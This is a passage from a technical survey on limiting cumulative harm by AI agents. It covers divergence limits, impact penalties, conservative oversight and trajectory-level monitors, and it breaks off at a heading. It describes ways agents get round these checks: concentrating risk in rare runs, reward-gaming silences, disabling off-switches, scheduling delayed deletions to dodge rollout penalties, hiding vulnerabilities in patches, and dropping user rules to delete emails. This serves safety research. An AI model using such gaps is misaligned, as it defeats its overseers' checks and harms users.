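Even the 10-nat limit is weak protection, since it allows an event that should never happen to occur in a fifth of runs. KL divergence averages over runs, so the agent can use its whole allowance on a few of them. Limits that respond more strongly to large increases in probability protect better. One is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ and subtracts 1, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. The table shows results for the same disaster under three limits of comparable size, each applied to the whole run.

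| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 10 nats | 21% |
| $\chi^2$ divergence of at most $e^{10}$ | 2 in a billion |
| No outcome more than $e^{10}$ times as likely, as for a quantilizer | 4 in $10^{18}$ |

If a KL limit were the only safeguard, it would have to be about 0.000035 nats for the entire run to keep the disaster to one run in a million. This figure uses an approximation from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), in which raising an event's probability from $p_0$ to a much larger but still small $p$ requires a KL divergence of about $p\ln(p/p_0)$ nats.

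A small divergence from the base policy may not limit the average cost at all. Suppose the base policy's cost exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. An agent that incurs a cost of at least a million in one run out of 1,000 has an expected cost of at least 1,000 and a divergence of about 0.02 nats. If it instead incurs a cost of at least a billion in one run out of a million, its expected cost is still at least 1,000, but the divergence is hundreds of times smaller. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme values are not exponentially rare, the mean can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. This can't happen with light tails, because the expected cost is then at most $\rho_\gamma(Z) + K/\gamma$ for any $\gamma$ at which $\rho_\gamma(Z)$, the base policy's entropic risk, is finite. Here $K$ is the divergence.

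Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on errors in learned rewards, and the two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. This is mildly reassuring about language-model training, but it is little evidence about agents whose actions can cause losses in the world, where heavy tails are common.

### When the base policy is itself a prediction

The base policy has so far been the trusted policy itself, but in practice it is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference matters. Suppose people never take some action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that copies this nearly perfect predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

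Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Any such model can be modified to behave normally until a certain unprecedented event, then pursue the agent's reward as well as possible. If the modification adds $\Delta$ bits, the new model starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one. The two models make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data can't change their relative weights. When the event happens, the predictor must still give the reward-seeking behaviour some weight, and switching to it adds at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, to the agent's KL divergence from the predictor. If $\Delta$ were 20, the switch would add at most 14 nats in total, whether the agent continued for a hundred steps or a million.

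As training data grows, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe limit on total divergence can rise only extremely slowly with the amount of data.

No real language model is such a predictor, so an experiment tested for the same behaviour in Mixtral-8x7B, an open model released in 2023. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens, and the unmodified model played the student. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies were, and this rating was the reward. The agent's design kept its total divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

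The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so a long exchange of silences scores well. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, as the agent established the pattern. After that, silence added little divergence because the base model now assigned it a high probability. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

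When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total divergence the same, the divergence per token fell. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a total of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token. The experiment supports this advice better than it supports the theorem. The theorem relies on a behaviour being simple because it is the best way to earn reward. Silence was simple but, as they acknowledge, not for that reason. They also left out one of their 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

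They propose instead a pessimistic imitator, which uses the same set of plausible theories as Bengio and colleagues' bound on the chance of harm. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. An agent's divergence from the demonstrator is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. A finite limit rules out anything the demonstrator would never do, but if the demonstrator might do something with probability $e^{-50}$, a 10-nat limit still allows the agent to do it with probability up to 21%.

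Requests for help become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody had a practical version of the imitator to test. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting a group of ordinary models unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

### Limits on states, and pessimism about rewards

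Another response is to compare the states that the two policies reach, as quantilal control does. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained an agent to control a simulated diabetes patient's insulin, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of the drug. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes any single action but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a general lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A $\chi^2$ penalty on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there can give such a bound if the proxy and true rewards are correlated under the base policy.

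In the insulin task, the base policy scored −72.6 on the true reward (in thousands), and an agent trained with no penalty scored −599. An agent with a per-action KL penalty scored −73.4, no better than the base policy. With the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions, the score was −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

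More recent evidence is less favourable. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any weight on such a penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and one that exploits the proxy. In two of four small gridworlds, no weight did so in any of ten training runs when the penalty was a KL penalty on visited states and actions. One of the two was a tomato-watering task, and Laidlaw and colleagues had found an improvement over the base policy in a task of that type. The results are compatible, since a penalty can allow some improvement and still rule out the best policy if that policy is as unusual as a harmful one.

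Other researchers have tried to correct the reward instead. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model designed to underrate doubtful answers, the policy did better without the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar pessimism to best-of-$n$ sampling and proves that it helps in a simplified model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still describes the KL penalty as the most common remedy, but objects that it limits how much the policy can learn. Its method instead steers training towards regions where the reward is more likely to be accurate. Without a limit on departures from the base policy, safety depends on the corrected reward being pessimistic about every harmful plan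 the agent can find, including plans made entirely of ordinary steps.

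## Impact penalties computed at each step

A developer with no trusted policy to imitate can charge the agent for changing the world. An impact penalty compares the state that the agent brings about with a baseline, a state that stands for how things would otherwise be. Its purpose is to prevent harm that the developer forgot to mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that must cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. Nobody can list everything the agent shouldn't break, but a general charge for change can make the detour worthwhile. An agent told to make an omelette still has to break eggs, so they subtract the penalty from the task reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions. The agent's total reward at step $t$ is

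$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent reaches, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. Once the diner has eaten it, nothing can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

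The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent does best by removing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

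*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The comparison also needs only the current state, whereas the inaction baseline requires simulating what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the run.

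Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds, and chose the penalty weight that gave the best score on a measure hidden from the agent. In a third task, a box blocked the agent's way, and they tested whether the agent would push it into a corner where it could never be retrieved. The table shows the results for penalties on changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals.

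| Task | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the diner's sushi alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline failed the box task with every baseline. Moving the box in either direction made a return impossible, so both moves incurred the maximum penalty. Breaking one vase would likewise incur the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

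### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The developer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_N$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the discounted reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

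$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which must be positive here.

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. Deleting the backups earns a task reward of 1, and compressing them earns 0.8 because it takes longer. There are three auxiliary goals:

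| Action | Restore old data | Run tests | Store new data | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Compress the backups | 9 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 10 | 8 | 13 |

The values for doing nothing add up to 25. With $\lambda = 1$, deleting scores $1 - 13/25 = 0.48$ and compressing scores $0.8 - 2/25 = 0.72$, so the agent compresses the backups. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.45, it deletes them.

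The penalty also counts gains, such as the extra room for new data. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent can achieve more by avoiding shutdown than by accepting it, so if only losses counted, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty.

The experiments compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards. The full version, which planned ahead with a perfect model, passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline, the agent rescued a vase from a belt and then put it back. With the starting-state baseline, the agent interfered with a moving pallet and disabled its own off-switch. The version that counted only losses also disabled the off-switch. In the box task, a version without the model needed only five random rewards to behave well, which suggests that actions damaging one goal often damage many others.

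*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells and received a penalty at each step. A hidden score covered the whole run, measuring how far the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

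AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks with a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network trained on random exploration. Compared with an agent trained without a penalty, it caused 28%, 63% and about 75% of the side effects in three static tasks, and 39% in a task where new cells appeared at random. It earned less reward in only one of the four. Penalising every difference from the starting state prevented more side effects in two of the static tasks, but the agent usually earned nothing when cells appeared at random. AUP was also sensitive to its settings. It performed unexpectedly poorly with four or eight auxiliary rewards, and the agent stopped moving when $\lambda$ was large enough.

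### Effects that arrive later

Comparing one action with one step of inaction can miss most of a delayed effect. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. At their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. The agent can get all 250 if it disables the switch immediately, and only 1 less if it does nothing for one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1 instead of 250.

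The proposed fix is an inaction rollout. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares the outcome with that of doing nothing throughout. One simulation now ends with the agent running and the other with it shut down, so the penalty is large.

Rollouts require a model of the world, and they can end before an action's effects appear. Suppose each rollout covers ten steps and the agent schedules a job that will delete the backups after 50 steps. The backups are intact at the end of both simulations, so the agent receives almost no penalty for scheduling the job. Once the deletion is less than ten steps away, it happens in both simulations, so it adds no penalty then either. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by averaging over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones.

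Doing nothing can also be a poor default. For example, if a car is on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task.

Even with a perfect rollout, the agent has no reason to prevent a delayed effect it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open a door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no further penalty if it leaves without closing the door.

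They therefore recommend returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the task, under which closing the door avoids the penalty. This baseline also brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the belt, so they use the task reward to separate good offsetting from bad. If the agent earns reward for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, it has no reason to put the vase back.

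Their own method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks that it could also have completed if it had done nothing. In gridworlds small enough for exact calculation, the method avoided both side effects and interference. A neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest task, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. None of these experiments included the door problem or a stepwise baseline, so the case for changing baselines rests on the argument.

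### When the sum bounds the total change

Small impacts can add up over a run, just as small chances of harm do, so a limit on each step's impact can still allow a large total change. Suppose a test blocks any action that changes an auxiliary goal's attainable value by more than 1%. An agent can still make 1,000 edits that each remove 0.1% of the remaining value, leaving only 37% of the original. Subtracting an impact penalty from the reward doesn't limit the total either, like a penalty on expected harm, so the developer must also cap the sum of the penalties.

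Whether such a cap works depends on how the developer calculates them. If nothing changes while the agent is inactive, each unscaled penalty measures the change from one state to the next. The total change can't exceed the sum of these changes. In a world that changes by itself, the rollouts must all end at the same time. Let $F_t(s)$ be the attainable value at the end of the run, step $T$, if the agent is in state $s$ after $t$ steps and does nothing from then on. If $s'_{t+1}$ is the state that follows from doing nothing in $s_t$, then $F_{t+1}(s'_{t+1}) = F_t(s_t)$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel:

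$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[F_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - F_{t+1}(s'_{t+1})\big] = F_T(s_T) - F_0(s_0).$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the value still attainable after the agent acts and the value that would have been attainable if it had never acted. Its size is at most the sum of the absolute stepwise differences, so a limit of $p$ per step limits the total to $Tp$ over $T$ steps. If chance affects the outcome, the same argument applies to expected values.

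The bound also requires adding the penalties without discounting or rescaling them. AUP divides each penalty by the current attainable value, which can hide a large gain in power. If 1,000 actions each raise the attainable value by 0.1%, for example by collecting access rights, the scaled penalties add up to 1, while the attainable value rises by 172%.

Even when the bound holds, minimising the sum of the penalties can favour the worse plan. Suppose the intact vase is worth 1. If the agent leaves the door open, the vase breaks and the penalties sum to 1. If it closes the door, the total change is 0, but the penalties sum to 2 when they count gains as well as losses, because saving the vase is another departure from what would now happen by default.

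An agent may also make a lasting change to avoid penalties for temporary ones. Suppose its work repeatedly brings it closer to some credentials and then further away, making 50 changes that each incur a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 5. If it gives up its access at the start, it incurs a single penalty of 1 instead. This lowers its total penalty even if it never intended to use the credentials.

### Recent work with language models

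AUP measures only the agent's own options, so an agent could damage something far away that belongs to someone else without being penalized, as long as the damage didn't affect anything the agent could do itself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection and instead puts a constraint on harm to the recipient of care ahead of the agent's objective. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests concern for others more directly, by measuring whether language-model agents will pay to avoid killing animals. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

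Other recent work applies related ideas to language-model agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses records of agents' runs to estimate empowerment, a measure of their control over future states. This could help detect when an agent is gaining power, but it can miss the destruction of one option if the agent creates another that keeps its total empowerment the same. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard called POLAR, which blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse.

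Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and for a cautious default. Its weight changes after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the target average and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight rises after a violation and falls after a harmless step. Suppose the default never causes a loss and the agent always chooses it once the weight reaches $\bar\lambda$. The weight then can't rise above $\bar\lambda + \eta$, and adding up the updates over $n$ steps gives

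$$\ell_0 + \cdots + \ell_{n-1} \le \alpha n + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta} + 1.$$

This guarantee covers the whole run and holds for any sequence of states, but it can be weak for short tasks. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\bar\lambda = 1$, it allows up to 16 violations in 100 steps.

In a test on 300 software problems, Overman and Bayati told a coding agent to hide a vulnerability in about half of its most thorough patches. With a 5% target, the method accepted a vulnerable patch for 5.0% of the problems and solved 14.3%. Always choosing the cautious patch solved 12.0%, and always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but accepted vulnerable patches 55.0% of the time. The problems were independent, so this test doesn't show whether the method limits changes that build up.

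A text-based game with 100 connected steps is more relevant. There, the penalty cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, against a target of 10%, and lowered the reward from 54 to 49. In a gridworld where the danger varied with the seasons, the reward was 70 with the adaptive weight and 62 for AUP with a fixed weight, at nearly the same rate of harm.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is irreversible.

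## Step-level and trajectory-level checks measured on language-model agents

The formula $1-(1-d)^T$ gives a cap on the chance of harm over a whole task, and it is exact if the agent's risk equals the per-step cap $d$ at every step. Data on language-model agents give some indication of whether their risk stays constant. Most of these data measure failure to complete a task, which usually harms nobody, but they help to show whether an error rate measured on short tasks predicts performance on long ones.

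### Half-lives for AI agents

The research organisation METR gives agents tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and records how long the same tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time (a constant hazard). If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ has a $2^{-t/h}$ chance of succeeding on a task of length $t$, so $h$ is a half-life and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

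The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fits human performance less well. About half of people succeeded on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% on tasks of 12 hours, where the model predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for 6 hours.) People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or the curve may combine results from people of different ability.

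In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is lower. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted chance of success on a four-hour task from 6% to 20%, but cuts the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The fits are therefore weak evidence of how long an agent can work at the high levels of reliability that matter for a safety limit.

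### What repeated runs add

A falling curve also doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing per minute on half of its tasks and a constant 0.1% chance on the other half. The average hazard across runs still going falls from 0.55% per minute at the start to 0.23% after 200 minutes, because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's type or Hamilton's, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

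Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard is constant or rises during the task. If a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, one run of length $t$ succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and two independent runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$. A single run of a task twice as long with the same hazard also succeeds with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The two probabilities remain equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the hazard rises during a task, a single run of length $2t$ is less likely to succeed than two runs of length $t$ are to both succeed. The single run that matches the probability of two successes is therefore shorter than $2t$.

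Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. For the strongest models, two successes were typically as likely as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. In the release with 170 tasks, the result was statistically significant for all five of these models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the release with 228 tasks, it was significant for nine of ten models, but for none when Zhao left out tasks whose human times were estimates. No model in either release showed a clearly falling hazard.

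The test still compares different tasks, so it can't show whether an agent gets worse as it works or whether long tasks are harder per minute of human time. It also assumes that repeated runs are independent. The models tested include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the risk therefore depends on the task. A developer who pools all tasks to estimate one risk per step will underestimate it for the hard ones, much as averaging over all runs understated the danger of the misconfigured credentials.

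### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task whose length could vary while every step stayed equally difficult. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

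If every step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of an error-free run falls to one half after $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps, or 69 steps at 99% accuracy. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per step would produce that result.

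To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with an error-free history, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

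Self-conditioning can't cause the first error, because the history contains no errors until then. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of error per step, which rises to 5% after its first error. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 9.5%, the same as if the rate never rose. But the expected number of errors increases from 0.10 to 0.33, and a run with any errors has 3.5 on average. If all errors are equally harmful, the expected harm more than triples, and all of it still occurs in the same 9.5% of runs. If the first error is harmless but makes serious errors more likely, the chance of serious harm rises too, so a safety test that uses only error-free histories will underestimate it.

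Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing earlier turns from the history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. In a separate test, models added up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's error rate would be about 0.01% per step.

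Sinha and colleagues present these results as observations about 2025 models, and say that training could change them. Their main measure also counts a run as failed after one error, although an agent doing real work can often notice and correct a mistake.

### When imitation errors stay small

Researchers studied a similar problem in imitation learning long before language-model agents. An imitator learns from a demonstrator's runs, so its training data covers only the situations the demonstrator reaches. Suppose the imitator has a 0.1% chance of departing from the demonstrator's behaviour at each step. If it loses 1 per departure and recovers immediately, the expected loss over 100 steps is 0.1. If it never recovers and loses 1 at every step from then on, the expected loss is about 5. The first loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$, and the second roughly in proportion to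 $T^2$.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) reviews how these rates depend on the number of demonstrations, $n$. Older bounds on the loss were proportional to $T^2/n$. A newer one, for demonstrators that don't randomise, is proportional to $T\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner considers. The standard training method maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions. This also maximises the probability of the complete runs, because the environment's responses don't depend on the policy being trained. More data therefore reduces the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. If that chance is $D$, the loss is at most $DT$. But if a developer knows only that the chance at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, $D$ can be nearly $\varepsilon T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

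Small continuous errors, such as a robot arm moving slightly too far, can also grow exponentially. Suppose the agent adds an error $e$ at every step, and the environment multiplies the existing deviation by $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = \eta x_t + e.$$

| Effect of the environment | Sum of deviations over 100 steps | Over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10% per step ($\eta = 0.9$) | $910e$ | $1{,}910e$ |
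| Leaves them unchanged ($\eta = 1$) | $5{,}050e$ | $20{,}100e$ |
| Enlarges them by 10% per step ($\eta = 1.1$) | 1.5 million $e$ | 21 billion $e$ |

Doubling the length roughly doubles the total in the first case, quadruples it in the second, and multiplies it by almost 14,000 in the third. The agent makes the same error at each step in all three cases, so they would all pass or all fail the same stepwise limit on the error.

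Cao and Xie study agents that choose from a finite list of actions and must therefore round a continuous movement to the nearest available one. If the environment is stable enough that deviations shrink exponentially, and the policy is smooth, the loss is at most of the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + T^2\varepsilon_q,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon_q$ is the rounding error. A policy is smooth here if a small change in the state changes its probabilities of acting only slightly. More demonstrations reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. The second is quadratic because rounding shifts the state a little, and each shift has a small chance of changing the agent's next action. Over $T$ steps, these chances add up to a multiple of $T\varepsilon_q$, and a changed action can affect the reward for the rest of the run.

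Stability isn't enough without smoothness. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which a rounding scheme has almost no error on the demonstrator's own runs, yet the imitator loses a fixed share of the reward at every step. Dividing the range of movement into equal bins is safer than using a learned scheme with a low average error. Another remedy is to simulate the demonstrator's run and carry out the actions chosen for the simulated states. This makes the rounding term proportional to $T$, but the agent needs an accurate model and doesn't react to what actually happens.

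The theory applies to language-model agents only by analogy, since there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two states of a software project. Tests and version control act somewhat like stable dynamics because they let an agent detect a bad edit and undo it, but they don't help when the agent sends an email or deletes the only backup.

### Judging the whole trajectory

Some harmful runs contain no step that looks harmful on its own. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation that is mostly ordinary medical guidance, with a few late passages revealing that the user wants to fake a fever. The paper's classifier reads the complete record of a run before deciding whether the run was unsafe. One part of the classifier compresses the record into 16 learned vectors, and another reads the full record together with these vectors.

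They tested it on three benchmarks. ASSEBench and Pre-Ex-Bench cover many kinds of risk in multi-turn interactions, and R-Judge has labels for complete runs. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model.

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentAuditor, which consults safety guidelines | 80.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
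| MAGE, which updates a memory after each step | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

TRACE had the highest accuracy on every benchmark with all four underlying models. However, the fine-tuned model was also trained on labels for complete runs, so its lower scores don't measure how much judging steps separately reduces accuracy. MAGE is the closest to a stepwise check because it must select what to store before later steps show what is relevant. With Qwen3-8B, TRACE's lead over MAGE was 8.4 percentage points on ASSEBench but only about 1 point on the other two benchmarks.

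The difference was clearer on long inputs. When Hong and colleagues increased the input length to more than 8,000 words on LongSafety, a benchmark of safety in long contexts, MAGE's safety score fell from about 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%.

TRACE still missed about 13% of the unsafe runs in ASSEBench with Qwen3-8B. It also judges a run only after it ends, when an agent acting in the world may already have done damage, whereas MAGE monitors the run as it happens. Hong and colleagues add that people can't read the compressed vectors, which makes a verdict harder to audit.

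### Rules that the agent was told long before

An action can also be harmful only because of something said much earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent does so at first. Many exchanges later, the user asks it to continue but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent deletes emails without asking. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure in 103 scenarios, including tasks with email, files and money. Nobody in the scenarios tries to attack or mislead the agent.

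Each scenario had a short and a long history, and the user either repeated the rule when resuming the task or didn't. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns. Shen and colleagues ran every version five times. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule.

| History | User repeats the rule | User doesn't repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
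| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The combination of a long history and an unrepeated rule caused the failure in GPT-5.5, but neither was enough alone. On Shen and colleagues' main measure, the agent obeyed the repeated rule but broke the unrepeated one in 11.5% of matched pairs. Across seven models, this figure ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. It can include chance differences between two runs, so the increase from 1.0% to 12.4% is better evidence that the agent lost track of the rule.

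They also prove a counterpart to the formula for a cap. If the chance of a violation is at least $\varepsilon$ at every opportunity, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If a user resumed ten independent tasks of this kind with GPT-5.5, the chance of at least one violation would be about 73%. With unlimited opportunities, a violation becomes certain if the minimum chances add up to infinity. If the agent improves fast enough, a violation may never happen. For example, chances of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%, so the chance of any violation is at most 20%.

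Their remedy, STAR-Guard, stores each rule when the user states it and adds it back to the conversation when a related task resumes. A second layer checks every proposed action against the stored rules before the agent can carry it out. With GPT-5.5, violations fell from 12.4% to zero, and safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. With zero violations in 515 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% if the runs are independent, or about 3% if all five runs of a scenario always agree.

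For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules cut the violation rate from 31.1% to 4.3%, and checking actions cut it to 2.1%. Doing both cut it to 1.9% and produced the most safe completions. STAR-Guard acts at individual steps but uses information from the whole history, so an overseer can catch some trajectory-level problems before the trajectory ends.

### What step-level checks are for

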